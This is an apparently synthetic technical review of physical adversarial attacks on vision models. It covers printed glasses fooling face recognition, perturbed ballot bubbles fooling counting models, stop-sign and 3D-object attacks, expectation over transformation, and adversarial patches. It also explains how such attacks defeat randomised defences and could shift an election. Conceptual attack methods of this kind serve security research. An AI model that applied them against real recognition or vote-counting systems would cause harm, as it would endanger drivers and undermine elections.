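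Three of the researchers wore the glasses in tests on two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. They took 30 to 50 photographs per session. The last column includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. An operator might set a threshold like this to keep impostors out.

| Network | Wearer | Avoided recognition | Target | Impersonated target | Above threshold |
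|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

An adversarial pattern can therefore still produce a chosen wrong answer after being printed and photographed. In digital tests on the same two networks, the frames had produced the chosen identity every time. On real faces they did so reliably for four of the six pairs and in about one photograph in six for the other two. Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, against the ten-person network, because it recognised him in every photograph when he wore the normal size. He was the only person in its training set who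 wore glasses, so the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

The wearers were tested under mild conditions, standing at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and keeping a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for a door inside a building, but not for a street camera. They also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without knowing its internals. They got it to return the chosen identity in all four cases, with an average of 25 to 134 queries, but never printed those glasses.

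In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel slightly without designing the changes for printing, while Sharif and colleagues strongly changed a small area, a pair of glasses, and designed it for the printer. Anybody can see the glasses, although an observer may not suspect an attack. Sharif and colleagues didn't test how people would react to them.

### Ballots on a flatbed of data, 2025 and 2026

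Since 2025, a group of voting-security researchers has repeated the print test on a much larger scale, using the bubbles that voters fill in on paper ballots. An attacker who controls a ballot-printing company could add faint noise to one candidate's empty bubble so that a counting machine reads it as filled. The setting suits a printed attack unusually well because the paper lies flat in the scanner and the attacker can use the same pattern on every ballot. The setting is still hypothetical, since machine learning has been proposed for American ballot counting but isn't fully integrated into it, and the researchers attacked networks they had trained themselves.

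In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked six models with full knowledge of their weights. At ε = 16, all six misclassified all 500 altered images of empty bubbles when given the digital files. After the images were printed on a laser printer and scanned with an office scanner, a simple linear classifier got every bubble wrong. The vision transformers CaiT and Twins got 13.6% and 84.4% right. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, got 96.2% right, and two other convolutional networks got all of them right.

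A model's vulnerability to digital adversarial images did not predict its vulnerability to printed ones. ResNet-20 had misclassified every digital bubble at ε = 4, while CaiT had classified them all correctly even at ε = 8. When the images were printed at ε = 16, CaiT was much more vulnerable than ResNet-20.

Printing is so destructive here partly because a laser printer has only black toner and imitates grey with patterns of tiny dots, a technique called dithering. Dithering caused errors even without an attack, and one small convolutional network's accuracy on ordinary bubbles fell from 100% to 75%. Mahmood and colleagues therefore used another network to clean the scans before classifying them, which restored that network's accuracy to 100%. Their attack did not account for the printer or the cleaning network. An attacker who computed gradients through the cleaning network, as Gu and Rigazio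 had done in 2014, might do better.

An election attack may not need a high success rate. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race that one candidate would win by 41.5% to 39.5%, with 12% of ballots left blank. Suppose every ballot carries a pattern that makes the machine read a vote for the trailing candidate one time in ten. Blank ballots then give that candidate another 1.2 points, for a total of 40.7%. When the pattern works on a ballot marked for the leader, the machine detects two votes and returns the ballot. If 30% of those voters submit it anyway and lose their vote, the leader drops to about 40.3%. The attack would therefore change the winner even at a destruction rate of 90%. But the many returned ballots might arouse suspicion, and an audit of the paper ballots could reveal that the count was wrong.

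In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of perturbation prints best. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples, with 1,000 bubbles for each combination of six attacks, six perturbation sizes and four models. A panel of six election-security experts looked at prints and chose the size at which each kind of noise would go unnoticed.

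The table gives the share of bubbles that each model classified correctly before and after printing, for three of the attacks. The L₁ attack limits the total change across all pixels, which allows large changes to a few of them. Half the bubbles were empty and half were filled, so a figure near 50% usually means the attack worked on all the empty ones and none of the filled ones.

| Model | L∞ attack | L₁ attack | L₂ attack |
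|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
| Linear classifier | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks most clearly for VGG-16. The L∞ and L₂ attacks fooled it every time with digital images but almost never with printed ones, while the L₁ attack was the weakest of the three digitally but the strongest in print. A printer that can't produce a faint grey may still reproduce a few dark specks, which would explain the result.

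Kamal and colleagues report that the L₁ attack was the most effective in print on three of the four models. That ranking is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, partly because the L₁ and L₂ attacks differ by only two bubbles in a thousand on CaiT. The comparison also depends on what the panel considered unnoticeable. The panel most often chose a limit of 20 for the L₁ attack, but the average was about 12, and at a limit of 8, VGG-16 classified 94.4% of the printed bubbles correctly. The more general finding that digital success doesn't predict printed success is much better supported, since both ballot studies found it with different training data.

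An attacker also cannot predict success from how faithfully the noise prints. Kamal and colleagues compared the printed and digital noise using three standard similarity measures, and none of them corresponded to how well the attacks worked. The noise from the single-pixel attack stayed closest to its digital original on two of the three measures, but the printed attack fooled none of the models.

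*Printed and Scanned* (2026), a study from another field, found the same problem without adversarial perturbations. It tested eight detectors of morphed portraits, which blend two faces into one. All eight became less accurate after the portraits were printed and scanned. The error rate of the detector that ranked second on digital images rose from 5.10% to 77.51%, far worse than guessing.

Both ballot studies assumed that the attacker knows the model, because American voting standards forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has settled how this rule applies to a network's weights, and they test attackers who don't have them. On digital images, three attacks that used only the model's answers to queries cut CaiT's accuracy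 to between 49.4% and 50.0%, about the same as the white-box attacks. But when Acharya and colleagues printed and scanned 20,000 black-box examples, the gap between digital and printed results was even larger than for white-box ones. Several of these attacks search for the nearest point at which the label changes, so their examples are probably close enough to that point for small changes from printing to undo the attack.

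## Distance and angle: the 2017 case that moving cameras remove the threat

By the end of 2016, printed adversarial images had fooled a network when a phone camera faced the page almost squarely, and printed glasses had done so at a fixed distance. A car sees a road sign from a changing distance and a changing angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement removes most of the danger. The paper, by four computer scientists at the University of Illinois, appeared in July, and its argument goes as follows:

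1. A car that approaches a sign films it from many distances and angles.
2. The camera has a fixed resolution, so it records the perturbation differently at each distance. The perturbation therefore fools the network only within a narrow range of views.
3. In most frames, then, the network recognises the sign.
4. The car's control system can take a rolling majority vote, accepting whatever most of the latest frames show, so a few wrong frames do no harm.
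5. Perturbations are weaker from far away, so the vote begins with many correct frames as soon as the sign comes into range.

Lu and colleagues tested how a perturbation's effect depends on distance and, in one small trial, on angle, but they did not test the vote.

### Printed signs at two distances

They first drove past stop signs and took 180 photographs with a phone from the passenger window, in ordinary light and from various distances and angles. Their main target was YOLO, a widely used object detector. A detector finds and names objects within a scene, which is closer to what a car needs than a classifier, which names the content of a whole image.

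Lu and colleagues cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and made three altered versions of each crop, using the fast gradient sign method, the iterative method and L-BFGS. For the fast method they set ε to 51, more than three times the largest value that Kurakin and colleagues had used in their printed images. Lu and colleagues chose large perturbations to show that even a strong attack would fail when the view changed. They also altered the last 30 photographs to fool a separate traffic sign classifier, which they had trained on German signs and their other 150 photographs.

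They then printed all the crops, clean and altered, on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. An A4 page is much smaller than a stop sign, so they considered these distances equivalent to a few metres on the road. The table shows how often YOLO found a stop sign in the photographs. It also shows the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that no longer worked once photographed.

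| Perturbation made for | Attack | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None (clean sign) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| YOLO | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean sign) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
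| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on YOLO fits the argument best. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected fewer than half as many altered signs as clean ones, but at 1.5 metres it detected almost as many. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

The fast attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked better from further away, with its destruction rate falling from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarseness of the pattern. The perturbations made for YOLO were too fine for a more distant camera to resolve, while those made for the classifier had broader patches that remained visible at 1.5 metres. The researchers concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

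This explanation agrees with the earlier results, in which blur and compression also removed fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. But it weakens the last step of the argument, because an attacker who chooses a coarse pattern may succeed even in the distant frames. The evidence for the exception is weak, since the 22% could be just two signs out of nine. YOLO also scored every photograph, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier, so this attack succeeded on a network it was not made for.

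### The drive and the odd angle

For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues made larger prints of a few clean and altered signs and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. They mounted the webcam on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO, running in the car, processed two frames per second.

YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. On one approach it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues attributed the mislabelling to low resolution and ordinary detection errors. The camera had to be closer to a print, clean or altered, than to a real sign before YOLO recognised it, probably because the prints were smaller and blurrier.

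The paper gives no count of approaches or frames for the drive, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The frame rate was also low. At that rate, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour would cover 5.6 metres between frames and record only about seven frames between 45 metres and 4 metres from the sign.

The evidence on angle comes from a single laboratory poster showing a clean stop sign and a version altered by the fast method. YOLO generally recognised both between 20 centimetres and 2 metres. But from one angle at about 20 centimetres, it consistently labelled the altered sign "toilet" while still recognising the clean one. Lu and colleagues called this a simple experiment and planned a more comprehensive one. It shows that angle can matter, but at a distance much shorter than any from which a car's camera would view a stop sign.

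### Missed signs without an attack

YOLO was a poor stop sign detector even without an attack. It detected 65% of the clean prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. In the digital files, it detected the sign in 30% of the original scenes and 11% of the crops. Lu and colleagues thought the prints were easier than the crops because the sign stood out against a contrasting background instead of filling the frame.

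These misses change what the rise from 32% to 86% means. Moving the camera from 0.5 to 1.5 metres hardly changed how many of the 100 signs altered by the iterative attack YOLO found (29 and then 27), but the number of clean signs it found fell from 65 to 28. The published destruction rates match 21 of those 65 signs (32%) and 24 of those 28 (86%). The 86% therefore covers only the signs whose clean versions YOLO could still find at 1.5 metres.

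YOLO missed 71 of the altered signs at one distance and 73 at the other, so it must have missed at least 44 of them at both. The attack can't have caused most of these misses, because it hid only four of the 28 signs that YOLO could find clean at 1.5 metres. The experiment is good evidence that this attack added few misses at the longer distance. But it doesn't show that a car would recognise an altered sign in most frames, because YOLO didn't recognise most of the clean signs either.

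In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow instead emphasised that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the detector. He was right at 0.5 metres, where the iterative attack cut the number of signs found by more than half.

The two distances also correspond to being so close to a real stop sign that a driving system has little time left to react. Even if the printed sign filled the width of the A4 page, a photograph from 1.5 metres would show it at the same size as a 30-inch stop sign about 5.4 metres away. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance at around 15 metres for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, so a car at that speed that first detects the sign at 5.4 metres will run past the line.

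### Attacks that weren't aimed at this problem

Lu and colleagues had to adapt attacks on classifiers to a detector. YOLO outputs a long list of numbers that give the positions of possible objects, the confidence that each is an object, and the confidence in each class. Their attack tried to bring every number close to zero so that YOLO would detect nothing. This worked on digital files, but it used much of the perturbation on numbers unrelated to stop signs. They acknowledged that this might have made their adversarial examples relatively weak, and proposed lowering only the confidence for the stop sign class in future work.

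The attacks also weren't designed for movement. The researchers computed each perturbation on one crop at one size, then checked whether it happened to work at other sizes. Sharif and colleagues had already gone further in 2016 by computing one pattern for a whole set of photographs of the wearer. Papernot told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would likely use a pattern designed to work at different angles.

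The high destruction rates are therefore evidence about attackers who ignore the camera's movement. The paper's abstract refers to "current constructions", a qualification missing from the title. Forsyth, one of the four, told Quartz that they had examined the small question of whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed". In October the same group described their explanation, based on scale and rotation, as speculation in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017).

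### How much a vote helps

Suppose the network misreads each frame with probability e, independently of the other frames, and the car accepts the majority of 11 frames. The vote is wrong if at least six frames are wrong, which has probability

P(wrong) = Σ C(11, k)·eᵏ·(1 − e)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. If e is 30%, the vote is wrong about 7.8% of the time. With 101 frames, the figure falls to about 0.001%.

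This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that the voters' errors are independent. The entry also notes that voters who don't influence one another can still make the same mistakes, for example because they all saw the same misleading evidence. Frames from a single approach have the same problem, as did those in the 30-frame estimate by Graese and colleagues. At 20 frames per second and 25 miles per hour, the camera moves only 56 centimetres between frames.

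The table shows what happens to an 11-frame vote when the assumptions fail.

| How the errors occur | Error rate per frame | Vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 30% | 7.8% |
| Independently on half of the approaches; in all frames or none on the other half | 30% | 19% |
| In all frames of an approach or in none | 30% | 30% |
| In exactly six frames of an approach or in none | 30% | 55% |
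| Independently in each frame | 60% | 75% |

If the frames of an approach are all right or all wrong, taking more of them doesn't help. The 55% is the worst case for an error rate of 30%, and it is worse than having no vote because every wrong frame falls in a vote that the attacker wins by the smallest possible margin. Dependence between errors can also help the defender. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues worked through every way in which three classifiers could each get six of ten objects right. The majority got between four and nine right, depending on how the errors overlapped.

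Lu and colleagues recommended taking several pictures in the same setting to distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary detection errors, because the ordinary ones are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". A vote across the pictures therefore removes ordinary errors but not adversarial ones.

If a perturbation works only in a narrow range of distances, this problem is worse for a rolling vote, because a car passes through those distances in one stretch. For example, if the perturbation works in 30 consecutive frames of a 100-frame approach, a vote over the whole approach gives the right answer. A rolling vote over the latest 11 frames becomes wrong at the sixth bad frame and stays wrong for 30 frames, so it delays the error by five frames without shortening it.

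A narrow range of sizes can also cover many frames. Wang and colleagues use the geometry of a simple camera, in which a sign of width L at distance D appears with width

s = f·L/D

where f is the focal length. Between 45 and 4 metres, the sign grows to about eleven times its initial width. But a car at a steady speed records half of its frames beyond 24.5 metres, and over that half of the approach the sign doesn't even double in width. A perturbation that works only on small images of the sign could therefore spoil half of the frames.

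If a network misreads more than half of the frames, taking a majority vote across frames helps the attacker, even when the errors are independent. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports an outdoor experiment in which a poster over a stop sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of the video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. If those errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 frames would be wrong about 95% of the time with the poster and 82% with the stickers.

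### Tracking instead of voting

Driving software commonly combines frames by tracking objects. It starts to track an object after detecting it in several frames in a row, and drops it after missing it in several frames in a row. Wang and colleagues report that Baidu's Apollo, a driving system, starts tracking after four detections and drops an object after six misses. For Autoware.AI, another driving system, the numbers are three and five. They also tested a research design that waits for 40 misses before it drops an object.

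They used these rules to test whether attacks from earlier papers would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size altered signs, placed them at the roadside as they would be in traffic, and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then applied those rates to a simulated car travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

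The car stopped every time, although the attack on one detector, YOLO v2, had an average success rate of 71.2%. This average has the same flaw as the 2017 destruction rates, because five of the nine distance bands it covers are ones where YOLO v2 never found the clean sign either. Another attack, on YOLO v3, reduced detection at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%. But at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake.

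For these attacks, Lu and colleagues were right that combining frames protects the car, but they had the effect of distance backwards. On YOLO v5, the attack had no effect between 5 and 15 metres, but between 25 and 30 metres it cut detection from 89.4% to 48.4%. By the end of 2017, three of the original four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had noticed the same tendency. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they found it hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

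Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car brakes in time. They ignored the last few metres, where the car can no longer stop, and matched the sign sizes used to compute the attacks to those a moving camera records. The violation rate rose from 0% to 100% for the attacks on YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour and YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour. The average increase was about 70 percentage points across all the conditions in which the car stopped for clean signs. At 25 miles per hour, where the car can brake later, the attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment.

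The simulation may have made these attacks look weaker than they are. It removed detections at random according to the rate for each distance band, so the misses within a band were independent. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any given set of six consecutive frames is under 5%. That chance can approach 60% if the misses come in long runs, and the software will then drop the sign far more often.

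Some cars have a stronger safeguard than either voting or tracking. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign readers commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment when it could cause the sign to be stored, not just in a majority of frames.

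### Later tests of distance and angle

An experiment in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) nearly repeated the 2017 print test, using altered traffic signs on A4 paper at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. It added views from 15 degrees to either side. The attack's success rate fell with distance, as it had for the perturbations made for YOLO, but hardly changed with angle. Fifteen degrees is a small angle, so the result doesn't show what happens when a car is almost level with the sign.

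Other recent attacks have worked over a wider range of conditions. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an overall success rate of 83.3% across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types. For stop signs, the rate was 85.4% on sunny days but 47.8% at night, when the attack was especially weak from further away. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which a speed limit sign with two printed bars on it was photographed at four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases.

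An attack can also use movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle whose appearance to a passing car changes with the viewing angle. This gradually shifts the detector's estimate of the vehicle's position from frame to frame. The tracking software then predicts a false path, and the passing car may react to it. Combining frames offers little protection because the errors together look like plausible movement.

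But in July 2017, nobody had published an attack designed for a camera that moves this freely, and Lu and colleagues ended their discussion by asking whether one was possible. If someone could construct examples that were adversarial under many or most viewing conditions, they expected researchers to learn a good deal from the method about how deep networks represent patterns. If not, they thought adversarial examples had a good chance of becoming "a curiosity with little practical impact". Athalye replied within days with images optimised over many views, and the question became how wide a range of views a single perturbation could cover.

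## Attacks optimised over many views, 2017 to 2018

On 17 July 2017, five days after Lu and colleagues published their case against the threat, Athalye replied on OpenAI's website. He accepted that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, like his own picture of a cat, which stopped fooling the network at a zoom of 1.002. But he had made that picture with an attack that optimised for only one size. When he optimised a perturbation for many sizes together, it fooled the network at all of them, even though he changed only the pixels that showed the cat.

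Athalye and Sutskever (2017) published the details the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They altered a picture of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 would label it "oil filter" at any zoom from 1 to 5. They set ε to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 brightness levels, and tried three attacks. Projected gradient descent on the picture at its original size worked only at that size. An attack on five copies, at zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, worked at those sizes but failed between them. The third attack, which drew random sizes from the whole range at every step, worked throughout the range.

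The five-copy attack failed because it overfitted, much as a network can memorise a small training set. The optimisation had only five views to satisfy, so it found a perturbation that depended on their details. Using new random views at every step avoids this because there is no small, fixed set to overfit.

The experiment only partly addressed Lu and colleagues' argument. It tested a classifier on a picture of a cat, and zooming in on a digital image keeps its detail, whereas a camera loses detail as it moves away from a sign. Athalye and Sutskever also printed their images and pointed a phone at them from several distances and angles. They reported that the attack still worked but gave no success rates.

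### How the averaging works

Athalye and Sutskever named their method expectation over transformation, or EOT. A transformation is anything that changes what the network receives, such as a rotation, a greater distance or dimmer light. The attacker doesn't know which transformation will occur, but can choose a plausible range and look for a perturbation that works well on average across it.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) kept the title *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for an expanded paper, in which they applied the method to solid objects. They looked for the altered input x′ that will

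maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ·E[‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

Here x is the original, y* is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over transformations t drawn from the chosen distribution. The term with P rewards a high probability for the attacker's label, and the term with λ penalises visible change. LAB is a way of recording colours in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The 2017 version had a fixed limit on the change to each pixel instead of this penalty.

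The computation goes as follows:

1. Choose a distribution of transformations, for example rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way.
2. Draw some transformations at random and apply each one to the current altered image.
3. For each result, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the image before the transformation.
4. Average these gradients and move the image a small step in that direction.
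5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Sampling works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random views give a rough estimate of the gradient over the whole distribution. The errors in these estimates tend to cancel over many steps.

Suppose the weights in the toy row of 200 pixels from the cropping experiments alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, and the camera is equally likely to show the row in place or shifted by one pixel. The average weight at each pixel over the two views is zero, except at the edges. Any pattern that raises the score in one view lowers it by the same amount in the other, so no perturbation works in both, however large it is.

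If the weights change sign only every eight pixels, the average keeps its full size at seven pixels out of eight. A perturbation of size ε then raises the score by 1.75ε in both views, compared with 2ε for a pattern that has to work in only one, so the attacker needs an ε about 14% larger to make up the difference. EOT therefore tends to discard fine patterns and keep coarse ones, which requires a somewhat larger perturbation for the same effect.

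### From flat pictures to solid objects

Athalye and colleagues attacked solid objects by keeping the shape and changing the texture, the flat image that software wraps around the shape. The network receives only a picture of the object from some direction, so the attacker needs to know how each texture value affects that picture.

For a fixed pose the relationship is simple. Each pixel that shows the object takes its colour from a small area of the texture, as a weighted average of the values there. A pixel midway between texture values of 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, gets 0.4. Pixels that miss the object show the background. If x is the list of texture values, the whole picture is

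t(x) = Mx + b

where M is a table of weights and b is the background. Turning the object changes M, but software can work out the new weights from the pose alone. Making the picture brighter or dimmer multiplies it by a number or adds one to it, which leaves the same kind of formula.

If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels of the picture, then Mᵀg is the gradient with respect to the texture. The gradient for each texture value is a weighted sum of the gradients for the pixels it colours. Texture values on the far side of the object have a gradient of zero in that view, so the attack has to sample views from all around the object to change them. An attacker can render as many views as they like on a computer and compute a gradient for each, without taking any photographs.

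The table shows the ranges that Athalye and colleagues used. Brightness, colour and noise are on the 0 to 1 scale, and camera distance and sideways or vertical shifts have no physical unit in the paper.

| What varied | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
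| Position | Anywhere in the frame | Shift of −0.05 to 0.05 | Shift of −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues used the wide colour ranges for printed objects because the 3D printer reproduced colours badly, even compared with an ordinary laser printer. Its colours varied from one print to the next, so a colour record like the one Sharif and colleagues made would have been of little use. Athalye and colleagues therefore treated colour error as one more random transformation. They expected that a better printer, or a finer model of its errors, would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

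### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues measured success by adversariality, the share of sampled views in which the network gives the attacker's chosen label. Mean adversariality was 96.4% over 1,000 flat images and 83.4% over 200 simulated 3D examples, each tested in 100 random poses. The network gave the 3D examples the correct label in only 1.1% of views and some other wrong label in about 15.5%. It labelled the unaltered objects correctly in 68.8% of views.

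The standard deviation around the mean of 83.4% was 21.7 points. Since no example can exceed 100%, which is less than 17 points above the mean, some examples must have been much weaker than average.

Athalye and colleagues then printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. If a car's software had taken a majority vote over these photographs, as Lu and colleagues had suggested for road signs, it would have chosen the attacker's label both times.

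labsix's public announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstated the paper's results. It said the network classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle", but the paper reported these results in 82 and 59 of 100 photographs, respectively. Those counts are also rough guides, since the photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down rather than choosing viewpoints at random.

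The experiments with objects gave much better evidence about angle than about distance. The optimisation varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0, which changes an object's apparent size by a factor of 1.2. A stop sign's apparent size changes by a factor of about eleven as a car approaches it. The flat images covered a factor of about 1.6, and only the 2017 experiment with the cat reached a factor of 5, by enlarging an image file.

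Athalye and colleagues found that wider distributions of transformations generally need larger perturbations. An image that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling needs a bigger change than one that must survive only a rotation of up to 30 degrees. For some distributions, no perturbation works, for example when the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. EOT also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on views outside the distribution the attacker chose, although the turtle did fool the network under very different kinds of lighting.

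The attack had two other limits, unrelated to the camera. It used Inception's weights, so it did not show that a printed object could fool a network the attacker had never seen. It also targeted a classifier rather than the kind of detector a car needs.

### A sticker for any scene

The turtle was an adversarial version of one particular object. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to make a sticker that anybody can print and that works next to almost anything. They looked for the patch p that will

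maximise E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A places the patch on image x at location l after rotating or scaling it by t. The average runs over images, locations and transformations together, so the patch can't depend on what else is in the picture. This matters because a pattern that works on many images won't necessarily work from many views. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues had found that universal perturbations, which fool a network on most images, were not automatically robust to transformations.

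In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person can still see the banana, along with a bright, strange sticker. Brown and colleagues did not try to make the change invisible, and argued that people who notice it may take it for art. They also disguised some patches as a tie-dye peace sign, and these kept much of the effect.

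They suggested that the patch works because of how people train classifiers. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item stands out most. To the network, the patch stands out more than any real object. This explanation fits one of their controls, in which an ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the patch.

Brown and colleagues tested the patches digitally on 400 random images for each patch size. They optimised one patch on five ImageNet networks and tested it on the same five. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. This also worked, but a patch meant to fool an unseen network in any scene and position must cover much more of the picture than a perturbation made for one image and one known network.

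The printed patch was more limited than the attack described in the paper's introduction, which needs no prior knowledge of the camera angle or the type of classifier. The instructions with the printable sticker say to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, and the banana photograph was a white-box attack, since VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch. On Demitasse, a phone app by another developer, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues thought this might be because they had not adjusted the colours for printing, as Sharif and colleagues had.

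### Random transformations as a defence

An image that EOT has prepared for unpredictable camera movement should also defeat a defender who deliberately moves the image. Luo and colleagues had argued in 2015 that a defender could always switch to a different crop. By early 2018 several defences relied on this kind of randomness, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested them against attackers who knew the range of possible changes but not which one the defender would draw.

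One defence, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image for Inception v3 to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then added a random border of zeros to bring it to 331. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. They attacked it with a perturbation optimised for a small, fixed set of combinations, and the network still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They dismissed optimising over a much larger set as "computationally impossible".

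The fixed set had the same weakness as the five enlarged cats, because the perturbation fitted the listed combinations and failed on the rest. EOT instead uses random samples to estimate the average over all 12,528 combinations. This attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at an ε of about 8 brightness levels. Every image received the attacker's chosen label, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

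EOT alone was enough to defeat the random cropping and rescaling defence of Guo and colleagues, but their image quilting defence required another step. Quilting rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean ones, a process that is random and also blocks the gradient. The attackers ran the real defence to get the network's output, then computed the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but it works because a useful defence has to return a picture that looks much like the original. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the defences.

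Random transformations give a defender little protection. The network must still recognise ordinary objects after the transformation, which limits how strong the transformations can be, and an attacker who knows their range can optimise over all of it. Secrecy might help somewhat, as Guo and colleagues say that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender does it.

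Randomness was only one way that defences hid their gradients. Of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference and said to withstand white-box attacks, seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness. The better of the two still classified 47% of a set of small images correctly at the same ε of about 8.

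### Good on average, bad from some directions

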